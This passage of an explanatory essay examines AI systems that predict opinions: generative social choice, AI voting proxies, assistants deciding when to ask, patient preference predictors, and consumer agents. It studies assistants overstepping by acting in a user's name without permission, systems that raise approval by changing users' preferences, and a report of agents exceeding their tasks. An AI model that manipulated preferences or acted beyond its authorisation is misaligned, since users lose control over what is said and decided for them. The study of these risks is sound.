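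With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The method looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people predicted to rate it highest, and sets those people aside. It then repeats this with the remaining 80 people until it has chosen five statements.

If the model answers every query perfectly, the resulting list has a property that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. For n people and k statements, let uᵢ(s) be person i's rating of statement s, and let ω(i) be the statement assigned to that person. The list would violate the property if some group of at least n/k people, some statement s and some threshold t met both of these conditions:

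uᵢ(s) ≥ t for everyone in the group

uᵢ(ω(i)) < t for everyone in the group

In the example, if 20 people would each rate a compromise statement at least 5 on a scale from 0 to 6, the method guarantees that at least one of them gets a statement they would rate 5 or higher. This guarantee covers any statement someone could write, not just those on an existing list.

However, the method has only predicted ratings for new statements. Suppose the model treats those 20 people as typical members of their party and predicts that they would rate the party's position 5, when they would actually rate it 2. Nothing would then lead the method to search for the compromise, and the list would violate the guarantee under people's real ratings even though it satisfied it under the predicted ones.

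Fish and colleagues tested the predictions on 100 Americans' opinions about abortion. GPT-4o read each person's written answers and their ratings of four statements, then predicted their rating of a fifth. It was off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It still did so 83.3% of the time when the ratings were two people's responses to the same statement, so it was distinguishing between people and not just recognising popular statements. As with the Habermas Machine, people had already given their views on the subject.

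The researchers then showed the five statements their method had produced to a new sample of 100 people and matched people to statements in equal groups. Of the 100, 84 said their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This result is encouraging, but it covers only one issue and shows only that people liked the statement matched to them.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Generative Social Choice*, showed that a weaker guarantee holds when the model makes mistakes, as long as its predicted rating for every person and statement is within a fixed distance of the real one and the statements it generates are close enough to the best possible. Under the weaker guarantee, a neglected group has to be larger, or its members more dissatisfied, before the list counts as unfair. The guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow. An average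 error of 0.93 doesn't show that every prediction is within a fixed distance, because the errors for a few people with unusual opinions could be much larger.

### How accurate guesses can reverse a vote

An AI voting proxy predicts how a person would vote and casts that vote for them. Suppose 1,000 people vote on the apartment law. Group A has 480 members, of whom 65% (312) support it, and group B has 520 members, of whom 40% (208) support it. In total, 520 people support the law, so it should pass.

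A proxy that knows only each person's group will be right most often if it gives everyone their group's majority view. Suppose 312 of the 480 people in group A support a law, as do 208 of the 520 people in group B. The law has majority support, 520 to 480, but the proxy casts 480 votes for it and 520 against, so it fails. The proxy is right about 62% of all 1,000 people, but it counts 168 opponents in group A as supporters and 208 supporters in group B as opponents. The second error is larger, so the proxy undercounts support by 40 votes.

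The proxy could instead draw each vote at random, with a 65% chance of support for members of group A and a 40% chance for members of group B. On average, this gives the correct total:

480 × 0.65 + 520 × 0.40 = 520

| Method | Votes for the law | People represented correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Real votes | 520 | 1,000 |
| Group's majority view | 480 | 624 |
| Random draw from the group's probability | 520 on average | 532 on average |

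The random draws correct the total but misrepresent more people. Each member of group A has a 65% chance of being assigned a vote in favour, whether they support the law or oppose it. On average, 234 opponents would be counted as supporters and 234 supporters as opponents. These errors cancel in the total, but 468 people would have the wrong vote recorded.

The result also depends on chance. The total would typically vary by about 15 votes from one set of draws to another, so the law would fail about one time in ten. Adding up the probabilities instead of drawing votes would remove this risk, because the total would always be 520. But each member of group A would then contribute 0.65 of a vote in favour, whatever they thought, and the total would be an estimate of public opinion rather than a count of people's votes.

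Both repairs need accurate probabilities. If a model exaggerated the difference between the groups and put support at 75% in group A and 25% in group B, the expected total would be 490, and the law would usually fail again.

### Tests of AI voting proxies

Real models make this kind of error. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model to predict how Americans voted in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, based on each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For the 5,141 people in the 2020 data, both models were right about 85% of the time, and Claude's predicted total for the Democratic candidate was off by only 3.1 points.

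The errors for some groups were much larger. Claude underestimated the Democratic vote among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points in all three elections and overestimated it among women, which made the gender gap about three times its real size. Both models overestimated the Democratic vote among Native Americans in 2020 by more than 13 points, although the data included only 89 of them. Pew's digital twins made similar errors, and in both cases the overall estimates were good enough to hide them.

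Repeating the predictions did not help, because Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of people. Drawing a vote from its answers is therefore almost the same as taking its best guess. When the profile contained only a person's race, gender or education, Claude's vote for each group was the same all 20 times. It behaved like the proxy in the example that assigns everyone their group's majority view.

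Qi and colleagues tried to correct the errors by removing details from the profiles. Leaving out gender reduced Claude's largest error for either gender by 42%, and leaving out education reduced its largest error for an education group by 64%. But leaving out race made Claude's estimate of Black voters' support for the Democrats 18.5 points too low, when it had been within one point of the real figure. None of these changes made the individual predictions significantly less accurate. Removing sensitive facts can therefore make a proxy fairer or less fair, and one cannot tell which from its overall accuracy.

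An instruction to represent minorities fairly also backfired. When the researchers told Claude not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community, its 2020 error for Native Americans grew from 12.4 to 25.8 points. The instruction implies that members of a community share the same preferences, so it may have encouraged the stereotyping it was meant to prevent.

Proxies can do more than follow party lines. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) reports that fine-tuned models predicted people's choices between policy proposals better than a rule based on their political orientation. Such a proxy might represent some of the people whose combinations of views are missing from Kumagae and Kaneko's simulated populations.

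The case for proxies may be strongest for people who would not otherwise vote. *Generative AI voting* (2024) simulated a city's vote on local projects and found that proxies for likely abstainers brought the result substantially closer to the one with full participation. Proxies for people with the profile of active voters made almost no difference. Proxies for abstainers can improve the overall result even if they are often wrong about individuals, provided their errors don't all favour the same side. Abstainers may still find that their proxy voted against their wishes.

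People could correct such mistakes if they checked what their proxies did, but few may bother. On the Habermolt website, users can edit anything their agent writes, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with the opinions, and some may not have read them. Correcting the agent's notes changes only its future contributions, so users would have to find and fix the same mistake in each earlier debate.

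## When a prediction may replace asking the person

An AI voting proxy acts on a guess about someone's opinion, and an assistant with access to a user's email could do so every day. Suppose it predicts that the user opposes the apartment law and could write to the city council in their name. The argument for sending the letter without asking is short:

1. A good assistant does what its user wants.
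2. The assistant can predict what the user wants.
3. So the assistant may act on its prediction.

Knowing what someone would decide doesn't give an assistant permission to decide it for them, so the conclusion that it can predict instead of asking wouldn't follow even if both premises were true. The premises are also open to question, because "what the user wants" can mean several things and some users have no view to predict yet. The argument still has some appeal, since people value helpers who don't need to be told everything.

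### What a user wants

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could be aligned with. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the letter.

| Target | The assistant does what... | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the user tells it to do | It sends nothing, because the user only asked about the law |
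| Expressed intentions | the user means | It explains the law well enough for the user to form a view |
| Revealed preferences | the user's behaviour suggests they prefer | It writes against the law |
| Informed preferences | the user would want if rational and informed | It writes in favour, if better information on rents would change their mind |
| Interests | is objectively best for the user | It writes in favour, if the user needs a cheaper flat |
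| Values | it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | It doesn't speak for the user without permission |

An opinion predictor comes closest to revealed preferences, because it infers what people want from what they have said or done. Gabriel sees no clear reason to give such preferences authority. People sometimes want things that harm them, or want to control how others live. They may also want too little because they have adapted to hardship. For example, a tenant may have lived in crowded flats for so long that they no longer hope for anything better. Preferences are also hard to infer, because many different preferences can explain the same behaviour and there is little evidence about situations that people rarely face.

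Predicting informed preferences instead of current ones would avoid some mistakes, but the predictions would be harder to check, because users can confirm what they think now but not what they would think if they were better informed. Gabriel favours aligning AI with values. Since people disagree about values, he looks for principles, such as human rights, that they could accept for different reasons.

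*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. In this account, people construct preferences from their reasons and values in each situation, so a model of someone's preferences in one context may not apply in another. The paper accepts that a system can reasonably maximise a score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually say how much quality they would give up for a lower price. Someone torn between property rights and local control may have no set amount of one that they would give up for the other.

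Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with the standards of a good assistant, which would still learn each user's preferences, but as information about how to help. It would avoid "unwarranted extrapolation of preferences" from one context to another, and it would help people with hard choices without pretending to know which option is better. The word "unwarranted" doesn't specify which extrapolations are acceptable, and they say that society will have to settle the standards. Still, their proposal weakens the first premise considerably. If a good assistant sometimes helps by leaving a choice open, predicting what the user would choose doesn't by itself justify making the choice for them.

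### Opinions that form when someone asks

The second premise assumes that the user already has a view of the apartment law. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people have no ready-made opinion on specific survey questions. They instead have a mixture of "considerations", or reasons for favouring one side or the other, and answer from whichever come to mind.

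This differs from Converse's view that many people have no meaningful opinion, and from his critics' view that people have a stable opinion that surveys measure badly. Zaller and Feldman draw on the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild's interviews with a man she calls Vincent Sartori, who couldn't decide whether the government should guarantee incomes because his many opinions on the subject conflicted. He thought that most rich people didn't deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work.

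Zaller and Feldman's theory explains why people's answers change over time and with question order. When interviewers asked Americans about relations with Russia and about government services in January and again in June 1980, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of respondents were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States, but 73% were willing if they had first answered whether American reporters should be allowed in Russia.

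Suppose the user has five considerations about the apartment law, three in favour and two against. They recall three at random and side with the majority. They will support the law in 7 of the 10 possible combinations, so the best available prediction is a 70% chance of support. If the assistant's question mentions local control, one of the considerations against, the user is certain to recall it, and the chance of support falls to 50%. If the question instead mentions rents, one of the considerations in favour, the chance rises to 83%.

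The 70% describes the user's own ambivalence, so more data about the user would not turn it into certainty. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues that a long-lasting copy of a person should reproduce the range of responses that person might give, since real people could have answered differently. That may be the right standard for a simulation, but a letter to the council has to take one side.

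The example also shows that an assistant can influence the opinion it is trying to predict. It might write, "You care about local control, so I've drafted a letter against the law. Shall I send it?" If the user agrees, the prediction seems correct, but the user might have agreed just as readily to a letter for the law that opened by mentioning rents. It would be more neutral for the assistant to ask what the user thinks before showing a draft, or to give a reason on each side.

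### When the assistant can change the preference

An assistant that talks to someone for months can influence more than that person's answer to one question. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences through such interactions. A system that only has to satisfy preferences could therefore succeed by changing what people want.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. In standard training, a fixed function R scores the system's actions. They add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, so the same action can receive different scores as the person changes. If developers add up the person's ratings at the time of each action, the system maximises:

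R_θ₀(action 0) + R_θ₁(action 1) + R_θ₂(action 2) + …

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He hates them at first and rates the first showing −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each later showing +100. The total is +100 after three steps and keeps growing. Judged by this total, the system should convert Bob, even though he originally never wanted to see conspiracy theories.

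Using Bob's original ratings throughout would avoid that result, but it could lock in preferences that a person would otherwise have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them.

| Who judges the system's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at the time of each action | The system gains by making the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
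| The person at the start | Early preferences can become locked in |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them develop further, and some unwanted influence remains |
| The person at each moment, provided the system doesn't change how they develop | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Tricks that work at once, such as clickbait, still pay |
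| One "correct" version of the person | Someone has to choose that version |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only option |

They compare the usual training on human feedback to judging by the person's opinions at the end, because people rate an answer after it could have influenced them. An assistant trained on whether users approve its letters could therefore raise its approval rate either by predicting their opinions better or by moving their opinions toward its predictions. The approval rate alone would not be enough to tell which had happened.

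Asking doesn't always solve the problem. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later asks it to order fast food. If the assistant asks what she wants, only the present Alice can answer. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

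### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Medical ethicists have debated acting on predictions in the most detail. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman who suffered a severe brain injury after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state, and her doctors needed to know whether to continue feeding her artificially. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

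*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports that about a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults can't make their own decisions when doctors need an important one from them. A surrogate, usually a relative, then tries to choose as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed software to help surrogates. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public which treatments they would want in various situations. The program would predict a patient's choice from the answers of people with similar traits, such as age and gender. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, now propose a personalised version. They would fine-tune a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, medical records and questionnaire answers.

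Critics object that an accurate prediction may still fail to respect the patient. Some argue that a decision made for someone should rest only on reasons that person would have considered, and few women would refuse a feeding tube just because most women their age would. Critics also argue that patients may care how the decision is made. A patient might want her family to decide even if they are more likely to get it wrong, or might not want anyone to infer her wishes from her social media posts.

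Earp and colleagues reply that human surrogates also guess, and often err. They write that when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, surrogates identify the patient's choice only slightly more often than chance. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies that compared surrogates' predictions with patients' answers, reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. These findings needn't conflict, because surrogates can score well on situations where nearly everyone wants the same thing.

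Software has reached similar accuracy. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report that an early prototype was right up to 70.6% of the time. Its developers included Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had criticised the proposal to personalise predictions as too optimistic.

Earp and colleagues also accuse some critics of a double standard. If a husband knows from a recent conversation that his wife would refuse a treatment, doctors listen to him even if he can't explain her reasons. This is a good reply to the demand that software understand the patient. However, a husband's authority comes from the law, his wife's choice of him or their relationship, not from his accuracy, so a program doesn't gain that authority by guessing better than he does.

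In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the use of software that predicts patients' preferences, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Patients may be more willing to give software a role. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know a patient's wishes. However accurate a predictor is, it has more authority if the patient agreed in advance to its use.

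Unlike S, an assistant's user can answer questions. This matters because, as Earp and colleagues acknowledge, predictors offer the most benefit when there is no other feasible way to learn what a patient wants. The medical case therefore gives little support to an assistant that guesses for convenience. Predictions may be more useful for writing drafts that the person can correct. Some commentators propose that the software draft a person's treatment instructions while the person can still change them. An assistant can likewise draft a letter for the user to correct, although Zaller and Feldman's findings suggest that the draft will influence what the user decides they think.

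### Weighing a question against a mistake

An assistant that asked about everything would be useless, so it needs a way to decide when to ask. Suppose that asking costs c in time and annoyance, a mistake costs L, and the prediction is right with probability p. If the assistant acts without asking, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. It should do so only if:

(1 − p) × L < c

Suppose a prediction is right 80% of the time and asking the person carries a loss of 1. If a mistake carries a loss of 50, acting on the prediction has an expected loss of 0.2 × 50 = 10, so the assistant should ask. If a mistake carries a loss of 3, the expected loss is 0.6, so the assistant should act. The two options are equal when a mistake carries a loss of 5.

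The rule can also give the accuracy an assistant would need:

p > 1 − c / L

If a mistake is 50 times as bad as asking a question, the prediction must be right more than 98% of the time to replace asking. In Park and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 was right only about 73% of the time, even with an interview and a person's other survey answers. At that accuracy, an assistant should act without asking only if a mistake is less than about 3.7 times as bad as asking. Few letters to a city council would meet that condition, because answering a question takes seconds and retracting a public statement can be embarrassing.

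The rule compares acting only with asking, but sometimes the assistant should do neither. If the user never wanted to contact the council, even asking about it interrupts them.

#### Poor calibration

The rule requires the true probability, but the assistant has only its own estimate. A model is well calibrated if its predictions are right as often as its confidence implies. Suppose a model assigns 98% confidence to predictions that are right only 80% of the time. If a mistake carries a loss of 40, the assistant would calculate an expected loss of 0.8 and act on the prediction, but the true expected loss is 8.

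Earp and colleagues warn that language models can sound confident with or without good evidence, and suggest developing predictors that output uncertainty estimates. Developers would have to check calibration among the predictions the assistant would act on, not just on average, because the rule selects the predictions with the highest stated confidence, and these will include many of the cases in which the model is overconfident. They would also have to check calibration separately for different groups and for new topics.

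#### Errors that many users share

A mistake that barely harms one user can do more harm when an assistant makes it for thousands. As with voting proxies, mistakes that favor both sides equally cancel out in the total, but mistakes that favor one side could make an evenly divided city look firmly opposed to the apartment law.

The rule gives the same answer in both cases because it is applied to one user at a time. Errors could realistically lean in one direction when everyone's predictions come from the same model. Starke and Jox worried that a model predicting patients' views could predict the view most common in its training data, even for patients who held the opposite one. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that better fine-tuning could solve, but agree that only testing can show how often it happens.

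#### The right to decide

If a prediction were certain to be correct, the expected loss would be zero and the rule would never require the assistant to ask. Yet a friend who knows exactly how you will vote is not allowed to fill in your ballot. The council takes a signed letter to mean that a resident has considered the law and decided to speak. If the assistant sent the letter without asking, the council would be wrong about that, even if the resident agreed with every word.

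One could add a cost D for taking the decision away from the person, which applies even when the prediction is right:

(1 − p) × L + D < c

If D is larger than c, the assistant must ask, however accurate its predictions are. D is close to zero for choosing an example in an explanation and very high for a vote or a signature. But this rule weighs the person's right to decide against the difficulty of asking, so the assistant could still override that right whenever asking became difficult enough, for instance because the user was asleep and the deadline was midnight. A fixed list of actions that always need approval would protect the right better, but the assistant would miss some deadlines.

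### Agents that send email and spend money

The choice between asking and acting already arises in consumer products. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its Dots agents to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. They can also start work without being asked. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television the user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

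The rule would divide the work in much the same way. Checking the policy does no harm if the user turns out not to care, but requesting a refund means contacting the shop in the user's name. Other reported limits on Dots follow a similar pattern. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, a Dot without an assigned task can read connected apps but can't send messages or change anything in them. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI запустила постійно активних агентів під назвою Dots* (2026) reports that the agents always ask before important or financial actions. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила dots* (2026) adds that users can choose other actions that need confirmation, and that password changes always require the person.

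Such limits don't cover opinions well. An email to the city council spends no money and changes no password, and whether it counts as important depends on who writes the list. But it attributes a political view to the user, and they can't take it back once a councillor has read it. For both reasons, it needs approval more than many purchases do. If a Dot reorders the user's usual coffee, it relies on a preference the user has shown many times, and the user can return the packet if the guess is wrong. A first donation to a campaign against the apartment law might cost the same, but it would rely on an extrapolated opinion.

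Limits also protect users only if the agent follows them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Dots AI agent* notes that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have reportedly gone beyond their intended tasks.

Users can give permission in advance so that an assistant needs to ask fewer questions. "Reorder coffee when I run out" is clear enough to act on, but "Handle my email" doesn't plainly include taking political positions. If the assistant predicts that the user would agree to this wider reading, it is guessing at the permission as well as the opinion. Permission to use data is also separate from permission to act. Someone might let an assistant read their old messages to learn how they write without letting it infer their politics. Earp and colleagues recommend asking patients in advance which sources a predictor may use and how much weight its predictions should have. Assistants could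 ask their users similar questions.

### Control over a model of oneself

An assistant that predicts someone's opinions well has, in effect, a model of that person, and other people could put questions to that model too. Joon Sung Park, who led the interview study, compares such a model to a self-portrait and to genetic data. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, he says that it should belong to and be controlled by the person it portrays. His team did not release its simulated participants to the public. Researchers must apply to use them. Participants can see in a log what their simulations are doing, and they can withdraw their consent and have their simulations removed.

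A commercial assistant could offer its users similar controls. A log might show that the assistant inferred "opposes the apartment law" in March, list the remarks behind the inference, and identify the two emails that used it. The user could then correct the stored opinion and write to the people who received the emails. Without a log, the user might learn of the mistake only when a councillor replied. A correction such as "I support the law" should take precedence over any later prediction on the subject.

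Users could also limit how long a model of them exists. Brunet proposes a "delegate", a partial copy of a person that performs one task, has a limited lifespan and leaves a short record when it ends. For example, a delegate for the housing debate might contain the user's views on rents and property but not on religion, and expire after the council votes. The proposal is untested, but it would reduce the chance that an assistant infers an opinion for one purpose and uses it for another.

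Earp and colleagues point out that a patient predictor could run on a local computer with an open model, so the personal data would never leave that computer. But a person's emails also contain the opinions of the people who wrote to them, and those people haven't agreed to let the model use their emails.

Users who own their stored profile still can't fully control what an assistant predicts about them. If a user deletes the profile, the assistant loses its record of what they said about guns and religion. But the general-purpose model that the assistant runs on still associates those opinions with views on housing, so after a few new remarks it could make the same guess about the user's views on housing.
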